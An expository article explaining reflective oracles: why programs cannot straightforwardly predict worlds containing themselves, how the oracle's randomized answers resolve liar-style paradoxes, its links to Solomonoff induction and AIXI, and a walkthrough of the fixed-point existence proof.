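# Reflective oracles: how idealized agents can predict worlds that contain themselves

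## Why can a program not simply predict a world that contains it?

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what randomized programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* to close a gap in the theory of rational choice. Decision theory and game theory both start from an ideal reasoner. This reasoner may be unsure which of several possible worlds it lives in, but for any one of those worlds it can work out exactly what each of its available actions would lead to. Real agents lack the computing power to do this, but Fallenstein and colleagues argued that even an agent with unlimited computing power can fail to do it when the world contains another reasoner just as capable.

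### Machines, oracles and self-reference

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It consists of a finite list of instructions that operate on an endless memory tape. On a given input, it either halts with an output or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt.

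A probabilistic Turing machine can also flip coins, so that it has a probability of giving each output. Those probabilities may fall short of one. Take a machine that flips two coins, outputs 1 on two heads, outputs 0 on two tails, and otherwise loops forever. It outputs 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, and the remaining half belongs to no output at all. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows for such a gap. For a machine that produces a sequence of bits, a semimeasure $\nu$ gives each finite string $x$ the probability $\nu(x)$ that the sequence starts with $x$, and it has to satisfy

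$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1).$$

If the right side is smaller, the difference is the probability that the machine outputs $x$ and then nothing more. If the two sides are equal for every $x$, and the empty string has probability one, the semimeasure is a probability measure.

An oracle is a black box that answers each question with 0 or 1. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which takes a program and an input and answers whether the program ever halts on that input. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this, but mathematicians can still prove what would follow from having such an oracle. An oracle machine is a probabilistic Turing machine that can also query an oracle and use its answers.

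A program can also obtain its own source code, by a method that follows from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. The program can't simply contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, the programmer writes a template with a blank in it and includes the instruction "take the text in the blank, and fill that text's own blank with a quotation of it". The programmer then fills the blank with the template's text. The finished program stores only the template, but it reconstructs its whole text when it follows the instruction. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and they call the technique quining. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the technique also yields two programs that each have access to the other's code. A theory of prediction therefore can't forbid self-reference, because if programs can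 make queries about programs, some will make queries about themselves.

### Two programs play Matching Pennies

Matching Pennies is a game for two players, called Even and Odd. Each chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Even wins a dollar if the choices match, and Odd wins it if they differ.

| Winnings (Even, Odd) | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
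| **Even: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose that both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited time and memory, and that each has the other's source code. The obvious plan is for Even to run Odd's program and copy its choice, and for Odd to run Even's program and choose the opposite. But Even's program then begins by running Odd's, which begins by running Even's, and so on, so neither ever chooses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point to a comic version of this regress in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups Westley has poisoned from what Westley will think that Vizzini thinks.

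Analyzing the opponent's code without running it might avoid the endless loop, but it would not solve the problem. Both programs are deterministic, so each plays either heads or tails, and the game must end in one of the table's four cells. If both play heads, Odd loses, but it would have played tails and won if it had acted on a correct prediction. If Even plays heads and Odd plays tails, Even loses, but a correct prediction would have led it to play tails and win. The other two cells are the same with heads and tails swapped. So no method lets both programs predict correctly and act on their predictions.

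The economist Ken Binmore described this difficulty decades earlier in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined that machines exchange their code numbers before play, so that each has every detail of the other's design. A universal Turing machine can predict another machine from such a description, but in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore says it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. By contrast, a spectator with enough computing power could forecast a game of Matching Pennies between two programs without paradox, because nothing in the game depends on the spectator's forecast.

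Classical game theory's answer is to let players randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose Even plays heads with probability $p$. Odd then wins with probability $p$ by playing tails and with probability $1-p$ by playing heads. If $p$ is above 1/2, Odd does best to always play tails, but Even would then do better never to play heads. If $p$ is below 1/2, Odd does best to always play heads, but Even would then do better to always play heads too. An equilibrium therefore requires $p = 1/2$, where Odd is indifferent between heads and tails. The same reasoning applied to Odd's strategy gives 1/2 again, so the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play heads with probability 1/2.

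That removes the contradiction but doesn't answer the original question. A program that flips a coin plays its part of the equilibrium without predicting anything, and against an opponent that always plays heads, it wins only half the time when it could win every time. Wyeth and colleagues object that the idea of an equilibrium doesn't explain why a player who reasons from its beliefs about the others should end up at any particular one. Fallenstein and colleagues object that a game-theoretic description has to begin with an explicit list of the players, as if they were a special kind of object, whereas in the real world a player is a physical thing like a rock or a cloud. They wanted an agent that finds its opponents inside the world it is reasoning about and reasons about them as it would about anything else there.

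### A halting oracle predicts only weaker machines

Because the problem began with programs that never finish, a halting oracle seems like a natural remedy. To learn whether machine $M$ outputs 1, Even can write a helper program that runs $M$, halts if the output is 1, and loops forever otherwise, then use the oracle to check whether the helper halts. With the oracle, Even would beat any ordinary deterministic program at Matching Pennies every time.

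If Odd has a halting oracle too, Even can no longer use one to predict Odd. Even's helper program would have to run Odd's program, which consults the oracle, and a halting oracle only takes questions about ordinary programs. No oracle can correctly predict all the machines that use it. If one could, a liar machine could obtain its own source code by quining, ask the oracle whether it will output 1, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong. Odd in Matching Pennies is a liar machine. This kind of reasoning is called the diagonal argument. It takes any supposed list or predictor of all machines in some class and constructs a machine in the same class that behaves differently from what the list or predictor gives for it.

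The most obvious way to relax the requirements on the oracle does not solve the problem. In the talk *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered an oracle that must be right about any program that outputs 0 or 1, but may give any answer about programs that loop forever. The liar machine makes one query to the oracle and then halts, so the oracle must still be right about it.

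Mathematicians usually respond with a hierarchy of oracles. A stronger oracle can answer questions about machines that use the halting oracle, a still stronger one can answer questions about machines that use that oracle, and so on. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe this hierarchy as what reflective oracles avoid. A machine on any level can predict every machine on the levels below, but the liar argument still applies to machines on its own level. Even always wins if it is one level above Odd, because it can predict Odd's move. If they are on the same level, the original problem remains, and this contest between equals was the case that needed explaining. A reflective oracle keeps to a single level by giving up the requirement that every question have a fixed answer.

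### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The same obstacle turns up in the two best-known mathematical accounts of ideal learning. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Its hypotheses are all the programs that might be generating the sequence. Each gets a prior weight that roughly halves with every extra bit of program length, so simple explanations start out ahead. The prediction is a mixture, that is, a weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict:

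$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

The probability that the next bit is 1, after the string $x$, is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Because the sum contains the term $w_i\nu_i(x)$, the mixture gives every string at least $w_i$ times the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives it. Most of the theory relies on this property, called dominance. Suppose a predictor's penalty at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that a mixture's total penalty can then exceed that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$, on any sequence of any length. For a hypothesis with weight 1/1024, the excess is at most 10.

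In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gave at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Sterkenburg uses this short version of Putnam's proof to show that a mixture over all computable hypotheses cannot itself be computable, so the mixture is not one of the hypotheses it includes.

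In the now-standard form of Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all semimeasures that some program can approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the mixture $\xi$ is one of these, so in a sense it is among its own hypotheses. But a world that responds to its predictions cannot be. Imagine a world that always outputs the bit to which $\xi$ assigns the lower probability, or 0 in case of a tie. If this world were a hypothesis with weight 1/1024, dominance would require $\xi$ to give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 1/1024. But $\xi$ gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first eleven bits at most 1/2048. With a smaller weight, the contradiction just takes more bits to appear. The example is not especially contrived, since Fallenstein and colleagues, who use a world of this kind, remark that one could do the same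 to a real predictor.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The history is the record of these so far. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. AIXI forms a Solomonoff-style mixture over the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It then plans ahead to choose the action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating them.

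Choosing the best action is harder than forming the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter say this puts AIXI at a more severe level of incomputability than the environments it considers. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, in general, no algorithm's successive guesses even converge on the best action. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. If two AIXIs play Matching Pennies repeatedly, each faces an environment made up of the game and the other player, and neither has a hypothesis that describes it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the usual theorem then no longer guarantees that the agents' predictions converge to the truth, or that their play approaches an equilibrium. This does not prove that they would play badly.

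Adding the missing hypothesis by hand does not work either. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Adding a second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses changes the first agent's mixture and therefore its best policy, which may now lie outside the second agent's hypotheses. Expanding the second agent's hypotheses to include that policy then creates the same problem for the first. Game theorists say that such agents lack a grain of truth. To have one, they would need a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

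## What is a reflective oracle?

A reflective oracle is a device that every machine in a class can query, even about machines that query it too. A query consists of an oracle machine $M$, an input $x$ and a rational threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. Roughly, the question is whether $M$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and the oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because $M$ may also query the oracle, the correct answer can depend on the oracle's other answers, or even on its answer to this same query. To handle this, the definition leaves a few answers open.

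### Machines that always halt

The simplest version covers machines that halt with probability one and output either 0 or 1. Let $\lambda_M^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $M$ outputs 1 on input $x$ when it uses the oracle $O$, and let $O(M,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query. Fallenstein and colleagues call the oracle reflective if every such query satisfies two conditions:

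$$\lambda_M^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,x,p)=1,$$

$$\lambda_M^O(1\mid x) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,x,p)=0.$$

If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and never consults the oracle, a reflective oracle must answer 1 at threshold 0.2 and 0 at threshold 0.4. At threshold 0.3 neither condition applies, so the oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0, or choose at random with any fixed probability. An answer of 1 at threshold $p$ therefore guarantees only that the machine's probability of outputting 1 is at least $p$, and an answer of 0 only that it is at most $p$.

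These conditions let us check whether a finished oracle is consistent, but they don't give a procedure for finding its answers. Once we fix the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, every machine's output probabilities are determined, and we can compare the oracle's answers with them. The oracle is reflective if every answer meets the conditions. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one reflective oracle exists.

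Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even if they repeat the same query. Games depend on this independence. In Matching Pennies, suppose Even makes one query and plays heads or tails according to a random answer. If a repeated query always got the same answer, Odd could make the same query, learn which side Even would play, and choose the other. With independent calls, Odd gets a fresh random answer, which carries no information about Even's.

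### Three machines that query themselves

The liar machine queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong, as Meulemans and colleagues confirm, so the oracle must answer randomly, giving 1 with some probability $a$. The definition permits a random answer only if the machine's probability of outputting 1, which is $1-a$, equals the threshold. So $a = 1/2$, and Leike and colleagues point out that this holds for every reflective oracle.

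The machine still contradicts each answer it gets. But the oracle's answers are about the machine's probability of outputting 1, not its output on a particular run, and that probability is 1/2. The oracle doesn't randomize about the liar machine at other thresholds. For example, it always answers 1 at 0.49 and always answers 0 at 0.51. The oracle's two answers also need not be equally likely. A liar machine that uses threshold 0.7 must output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle answers its query with 1 only 30% of the time.

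A machine can force the oracle to randomize without reversing the answer outright. Suppose a machine queries itself at threshold 1/2, then outputs 1 with probability 0.3 if the answer is 1 and with probability 0.9 if the answer is 0. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is

$$0.3a + 0.9(1-a) = 0.9 - 0.6a.$$

If $a=1$, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle should have answered 0. If $a=0$, that probability is 0.9, so the oracle should have answered 1. The oracle must therefore randomize, which requires $0.9-0.6a = 1/2$, and hence $a=2/3$. The machine outputs 1 half the time, as the liar machine does, but here the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

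Now take a machine that queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the answer. It outputs 1 with probability $a$, the probability that the oracle answers 1. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, by the same reasoning. An even split works too, because the machine's probability of outputting 1 then equals the threshold. No other value of $a$ works. With $a = 0.6$, for instance, the machine's probability would be above the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

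Reflective oracles are therefore not unique. Each of the values 0, 1/2 and 1 belongs to some complete reflective oracle. The machine's code doesn't determine the value, so to know what the machine does, we have to know which oracle it uses. Two agents with different reflective oracles could both reason flawlessly and still disagree about what the machine does, so the theory gives all its agents the same oracle.

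### Finding a probability by binary search

A single answer only compares a probability with a threshold, but a series of answers can narrow the probability to a small interval. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, a query at 1/2 gets the answer 0, so the probability lies between 0 and 1/2. A query at 1/4 gets 1, one at 3/8 gets 0, and one at 5/16 gets 0. After these four queries, the probability lies between 1/4 and 5/16. Each further query halves the interval, so ten queries in total narrow it to less than 1/1000.

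The search works even if a threshold exactly equals the probability. If the machine flips a fair coin, the query at 1/2 may get either answer. If the answer is 1, the search continues between 1/2 and 1, every later answer is 0, and the interval shrinks toward 1/2 from above. If it is 0, the interval shrinks toward 1/2 from below. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that the search always converges to the correct value, whatever the oracle answers at the threshold.

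The search can't establish that the probability is *exactly* 1/2. A machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.5001 could produce the same first ten answers as a fair coin, and however many queries the search makes, a small enough difference could still go undetected. Repeating the query at threshold 1/2 can sometimes settle the question. If the oracle answers 1 one time and 0 another, the probability must be exactly 1/2, because at any other value its answer would never vary. But a run of identical answers doesn't show whether the probability is 1/2, because the oracle may also give the same answer every time at exactly 1/2.

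If some machine could always detect when a probability exactly equals a given number, a new paradox would follow. Another machine could then output 1 if its own probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, and otherwise flip a fair coin. If that probability is 1/2, the machine outputs 1 for certain, so the probability is 1. If it is anything else, the machine flips the coin, so the probability is 1/2.

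We can try to build this machine with the repeated query as its test. It queries itself twice at threshold 1/2, outputs 1 if the two answers differ, and flips a fair coin if they agree. The answers differ with probability $2a(1-a)$, so the machine outputs 1 with probability

$$2a(1-a) + \tfrac12\bigl(1-2a(1-a)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + a(1-a).$$

For any $a$ strictly between 0 and 1, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which contradicts $a<1$. The only consistent values are therefore $a=0$ and $a=1$. In both cases the answers always agree, so the machine always flips its coin and its probability is exactly 1/2, although its test never detects this. The oracle had to randomize at the threshold for the liar machine, but it cannot do so here. The definition allows both because it does not restrict the oracle's answers when the probability equals the threshold.

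### Machines that may never halt

 Some machines may loop forever, like the two-coin machine from the previous section, which outputs 1 and 0 with probability 1/4 each. For such machines, Fallenstein and colleagues keep the condition for answering 1 and change the condition for answering 0 to

$$\lambda_M^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,x,p)=0.$$

For a machine that always halts, this condition is equivalent to the earlier one. For the two-coin machine, the oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 1/4 and 0 at thresholds above 3/4. The gap between these thresholds is as wide as the machine's probability of looping. The oracle's answer is unconstrained there, as if it could assign that probability to either output.

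This freedom also keeps the oracle consistent when a machine is designed to contradict it by not halting. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2, loops forever if the answer is 1, and outputs 1 if the answer is 0. The oracle can always answer 1. The machine then outputs nothing, and the answer breaks no rule, because the oracle only has to answer 0 if the machine outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2. For the same reason, an answer of 1 is no evidence that a machine halts, so a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle.

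A stricter version of the definition limits how the oracle may use the gap. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states it compactly. For each machine and input there must be a single cutoff $q$ with

$$\lambda_M^O(1\mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1-\lambda_M^O(0\mid x).$$

The oracle always answers 1 if $p<q$, always answers 0 if $p>q$, and may randomize only if $p=q$. If the machine halts with probability one, both ends of the range are equal, and $q$ is the probability that the machine outputs 1.

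The cutoff turns a semimeasure into a full probability distribution, the machine's completion:

$$\bar\lambda_M^O(1\mid x)=q, \qquad \bar\lambda_M^O(0\mid x)=1-q.$$

If the cutoff for the two-coin machine is 0.6, its completion raises the probability of output 1 from 0.25 to 0.6 and the probability of output 0 from 0.25 to 0.4. Completion never lowers the probability of either output. For a machine that predicts a sequence one bit at a time, multiplying the completed probabilities of successive bits gives a probability measure over infinite sequences, so no probability is lost to looping.

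The binary search finds $q$ just as it found an ordinary output probability. It never runs $M$, which might loop, and only refers to $M$'s code in its queries. Another machine can use the search to sample from the completion. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while it narrows down $q$. When it can tell which is larger, it outputs 1 if the random number is below $q$ and 0 if it is above. It runs forever only if the two are equal, which has probability zero. So for every machine that might loop, there is another that almost surely halts and outputs 1 and 0 with the completed probabilities.

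Completion is partly arbitrary. Wyeth and colleagues note that two programs with identical output probabilities can have different completions. In the extreme case of a machine that loops forever on every input, the cutoffs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. For any probability measure, some reflective oracle completes this machine to that measure. The completed part of a distribution is therefore a convention that the oracle fixes, and it holds no information about what the machine would have output if it had run longer.

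### Strict and loose definitions

Leike and colleagues (2016) use a looser definition with only the two conditions and no cutoff. Their oracle may randomize anywhere in the gap. For the two-coin machine, it could flip a fair coin at every threshold from 1/4 to 3/4. It could even answer 0 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.6, although no single probability is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. Wyeth and colleagues call the strict kind a "step" reflective oracle, since its answer drops from 1 to 0 in one step as the threshold rises.

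The two definitions agree on machines that always halt. In the gap, though, a binary search with a loose oracle can converge to different points on different runs. If the oracle flips a fair coin throughout the two-coin machine's gap, the search may end anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average end point, which by symmetry is 1/2 here. A single search doesn't give this average, but Wyeth and colleagues show how to get it. The sampling machine described above still works with a loose oracle, and it outputs 1 with probability exactly equal to the average. Because the sampling machine halts with probability one, a binary search on it, instead of on the original machine, converges to the average every time.

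The 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues fits neither label perfectly. Its stated conditions don't require a cutoff in the gap, but the oracle its existence proof constructs has one for every machine. Wyeth and colleagues credit the paper with the strict definition.

The difference matters more when machines have more than two possible outputs, such as an agent choosing among several actions. A query then also specifies an output, and each output has its own cutoff. Consider a machine with three possible outputs that never halts. If we set each cutoff separately, all three could be 1/2, which adds up to 3/2, but probabilities must sum to one. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the cutoffs to sum to one. They say that the loose definition is hard to extend in this way, though it slightly simplifies the proof that an algorithm's successive guesses can converge to a reflective oracle.

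### From truth predicates to oracle machines

The idea of using probabilities to avoid a self-reference paradox came to this field from mathematical logic. In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a liar sentence, which asserts its own falsehood. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around part of this problem by showing that a language can contain a function that gives the probabilities of its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, the language can assign probability one to the statement that it does. As with a reflective oracle,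 the guarantee covers ranges and not exact values.

Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) combined this principle with mixed strategies from game theory to model agents that reason about each other. Its central device was a function of two sentences that cannot both be true. The function's value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is. For example, the sentences could be "this machine outputs 1 with probability below $p$" and "this machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$". Neither is true if the probability is exactly $p$. Fallenstein allowed only sentences that, if true, stay true under any small enough change in the function's values. Strict inequalities can meet this condition, but a small change generally makes an exact equality false.

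The post relied on advanced set theory, and Christiano suggested in a comment that probabilistic Turing machines would make the idea easier to follow. He had discussed that approach with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor the next month. Given a machine and a number $n$, his oracle would return a rational number within $1/n$ of some point in the interval from the probability that the machine outputs 1 to one minus the probability that it outputs 0. Fallenstein adopted Christiano's suggestion of using these machines but had the oracle compare a probability with a threshold instead.

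At first, the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability one no matter how the oracle behaves. Benya Fallenstein (2015) removed that restriction in *Multibit reflective oracles*, after an exchange with Christiano. If a machine stops producing output, the new oracle answers as though the output continued, with an arbitrary distribution over the remaining bits. Every query therefore has a single cutoff, as in the strict definition, though in that post an answer of 1 means the threshold is above the probability. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano published their joint paper later that year.

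## Why must a reflective oracle exist?

The definition of a reflective oracle sets conditions on its answers, but doesn't guarantee that any set of answers meets them all. The liar machine has a consistent answer, but it only queries the oracle about itself. In general, the correct answer about one machine may depend on the answers about many others, whose behavior depends in turn on the answer about the first. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a consistent set of answers always exists, even for infinitely many machines at once. They proved this by considering an arbitrary guess at all the answers and working out which answers would be correct if the oracle gave the guessed ones. Most guesses are not correct by this standard, but a fixed-point theorem shows that at least one is.

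### The liar machine on a graph

Suppose we guess that the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$ when the liar machine queries it at threshold 1/2. The machine outputs the opposite of the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-a$, and the definition determines how the oracle should answer. Let $F(a)$ be the set of acceptable probabilities of answering 1:

$$F(a)=\begin{cases}\{1\} & \text{if } a<1/2,\\ [0,1] & \text{if } a=1/2,\\ \{0\} & \text{if } a>1/2.\end{cases}$$

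If we guess 0.2, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle should always answer 1. If we guess 0.9, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.1, so the oracle should always answer 0. Both guesses are inconsistent. A consistent guess is a fixed point, here meaning a number $a$ that belongs to its own set $F(a)$. Mathematicians call $F$ a correspondence because it assigns each number a set of values instead of a single value.

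We can draw $F$ with the guess on the horizontal axis and the acceptable values on the vertical axis. The graph runs along height 1 until the guess reaches 1/2, drops straight down to height 0, and stays there. The fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal, the line on which both coordinates are equal. The only one is at 1/2, halfway down the drop.

The graph has a vertical part only because the oracle may randomize its answer when the machine's probability equals the threshold. If it couldn't randomize, only the two ends of the vertical part would remain, and the diagonal would pass between them. A rule for ties wouldn't help. If the rule made the oracle answer 1, only the top end would remain, and the graph would still miss the diagonal.

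For the machine that outputs the oracle's answer about itself, the graph stays at height 0 until 1/2, rises vertically to height 1 and stays there. It meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, the three consistent values found earlier.

We can show that such a graph must meet the diagonal by first replacing its vertical part with a steep slope. This gives the graph of a continuous function whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The new graph can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. As the slope approaches vertical, some infinite sequence of these meeting points converges to a point on the diagonal. That point also lies on the original graph, because the vertical part leaves no gap.

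With two machines that query the oracle about each other, a guess is a point in a square, and with three queries it is a point in a cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then replaces the crossing argument, because every continuous function from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to correspondences. His theorem requires every set $F(a)$ to be non-empty and convex. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the interval from 0 to 1 is convex but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not. The graph must also be closed, which means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

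### A guess about every machine

For the general proof, Fallenstein and colleagues count a machine's tape contents as part of the machine. A machine interrupted partway through a run then also counts as a machine, so each step of a computation turns one machine into another. The input is already on the tape, so a query needs only a machine $M$ and a threshold $p$.

A guess consists of two functions. The number $\mathrm{query}(M,p)$ is the guessed probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query $(M,p)$, and $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ is the guessed probability that $M$ outputs 1. Any numbers from 0 to 1 are allowed at this stage, so a guess may give $\mathrm{eval}(M)=0.9$ even for a machine that immediately outputs 0.

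The proof then defines which new pairs, $\mathrm{query}'$ and $\mathrm{eval}'$, count as updates of the guess. The rule for the oracle's answers comes from the definition of a reflective oracle:

$$\mathrm{query}'(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{eval}(M)>p,\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{eval}(M)<p,\\ \text{anything from 0 to 1} & \text{if } \mathrm{eval}(M)=p.\end{cases}$$

The rule for $\mathrm{eval}'(M)$ depends on the first step that $M$ takes.

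| First step of $M$ | Updated value $\mathrm{eval}'(M)$ |
|---|---|
| A deterministic step that leads to $N$ | $\mathrm{eval}(N)$ |
| A coin flip that leads to $N$ with probability $r$ and otherwise to $N'$ | $r\,\mathrm{eval}(N)+(1-r)\,\mathrm{eval}(N')$ |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| A query $(L,p)$ that leads to $N$ on the answer 1 and to $N'$ on the answer 0 | $s\,\mathrm{eval}(N)+(1-s)\,\mathrm{eval}(N')$, where $s=\mathrm{query}(L,p)$ |

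If $M$ halts with any other output, the updated value may be anything from 0 to 1.

Each rule looks only one step ahead, so an update never has to run a machine to the end. This matters for machines that loop. Take the two-coin machine, which enters a loop half the time. Suppose that a guess is one of its own updates. Inside the loop, the rules require only that each state have the same value as the next, so they all share some value $\ell$, which could be any number from 0 to 1. The value at the start is therefore

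$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,\ell=\tfrac14+\tfrac{\ell}{2}.$$

This can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, which is exactly the range the definition allows for this machine's cutoff. The earlier example cutoff of 0.6 corresponds to $\ell=0.7$.

### Why some guess is its own update

A guess is an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1, with one number for each machine and one for each query, so we can treat it as a point in an infinite-dimensional cube. Kakutani's theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, but Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to a class of infinite-dimensional spaces that includes this one. The resulting Kakutani–Fan theorem has conditions on the space of guesses and on the updates.

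The space has to be convex and compact. It is convex because any weighted average of two guesses is another guess. Compact here means that every infinite sequence of guesses has a subsequence in which each number on the list converges to a limit, and these limits together form a guess. We can find one by choosing a subsequence in which the first number converges, thinning it out so that the second converges too, and continuing down the list. The first guess of the first subsequence, the second guess of the second, and so on make up a sequence in which every number converges. The limits lie between 0 and 1, so they form a guess.

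Neither convexity nor compactness can be dropped. A circle is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is convex, but halving moves every number in it. This set is not compact because it lacks the endpoint 0, which would have been the fixed point.

For each guess, the set of updates has to be non-empty, closed and convex. The rules apply to each number on the list separately, and either fix its updated value or allow any value from 0 to 1. A single number and the interval from 0 to 1 are both non-empty, closed and convex, and so is any set built by choosing from them independently.

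The last condition is that the correspondence has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of guesses converges, and we choose an update for each guess so that the updates also converge, then the limit of the updates is an update of the limit guess. The rules for $\mathrm{eval}'$ satisfy this condition because they only add and multiply a few numbers, and sums and products converge when their parts do. For $\mathrm{query}'$, if $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ is above $p$ in the limit guess, it is also above $p` from some point in the sequence onward. From there on, every update has the oracle answering 1 for certain, so the limit of the updates does too. The same reasoning works below $p$. If $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ equals $p$ in the limit guess, the condition holds because any answer is acceptable.

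The Kakutani–Fan theorem now shows that some guess is one of its own updates, but not how to find it. Repeating the update may never reach such a guess. If we start the liar machine at 0.2, the next value is 1, then 0, and the values alternate forever. For certain finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof that uses Nash equilibria. Leike and colleagues later described a search that converges to a reflective oracle, though they rely on the existence theorem to show that the search can always continue.

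### Why the fixed point is a reflective oracle

Let the oracle answer each query with the probability that the fixed point gives. We still have to show that $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ has the right relation to what $M$ actually does with this oracle, since so far it is only a number that satisfies some one-step rules. Fallenstein and colleagues do this by induction on running time. For every machine $M$ and every number of steps $T$, the claim is that

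$$P(M \text{ outputs 1 within } T \text{ steps})\;\le\;\mathrm{eval}(M)\;\le\;1-P(M \text{ outputs 0 within } T \text{ steps}).$$

For $T=0$, the claim is that $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the claim holds for every machine at some $T$. If $M$ halts on its first step, its value is correct by the halting rules. Otherwise, $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ is a weighted average of the values of the machines that this step can lead to. The probability that $M$ outputs 1 within $T+1$ steps is the average, with the same weights, of those machines' probabilities of outputting 1 within $T$ steps. The same holds for output 0, so both inequalities carry over to $T+1$. For a step that queries the oracle, the weights match because each call is independent and returns 1 with the probability that $\mathrm{query}$ gives.

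If a machine always halts, the bounds on $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ converge to a single value. Suppose $M$ flips a fair coin until the first heads, then outputs 1 if the number of flips was odd and 0 if it was even. The bounds are 1/2 and 1 after one flip, 1/2 and 3/4 after two, and 5/8 and 3/4 after three. They converge to 2/3, the probability that $M$ outputs 1. For the two-coin machine, the bounds reach 1/4 and 3/4 once both coins have landed, and stay there.

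In the limit of unlimited time, $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ lies between the probability that $M$ outputs 1 and one minus the probability that it outputs 0. The rule for $\mathrm{query}'$ makes the oracle always answer 1 at thresholds below $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ and always 0 at thresholds above it. So $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ is the machine's cutoff, and the oracle satisfies the strict definition.

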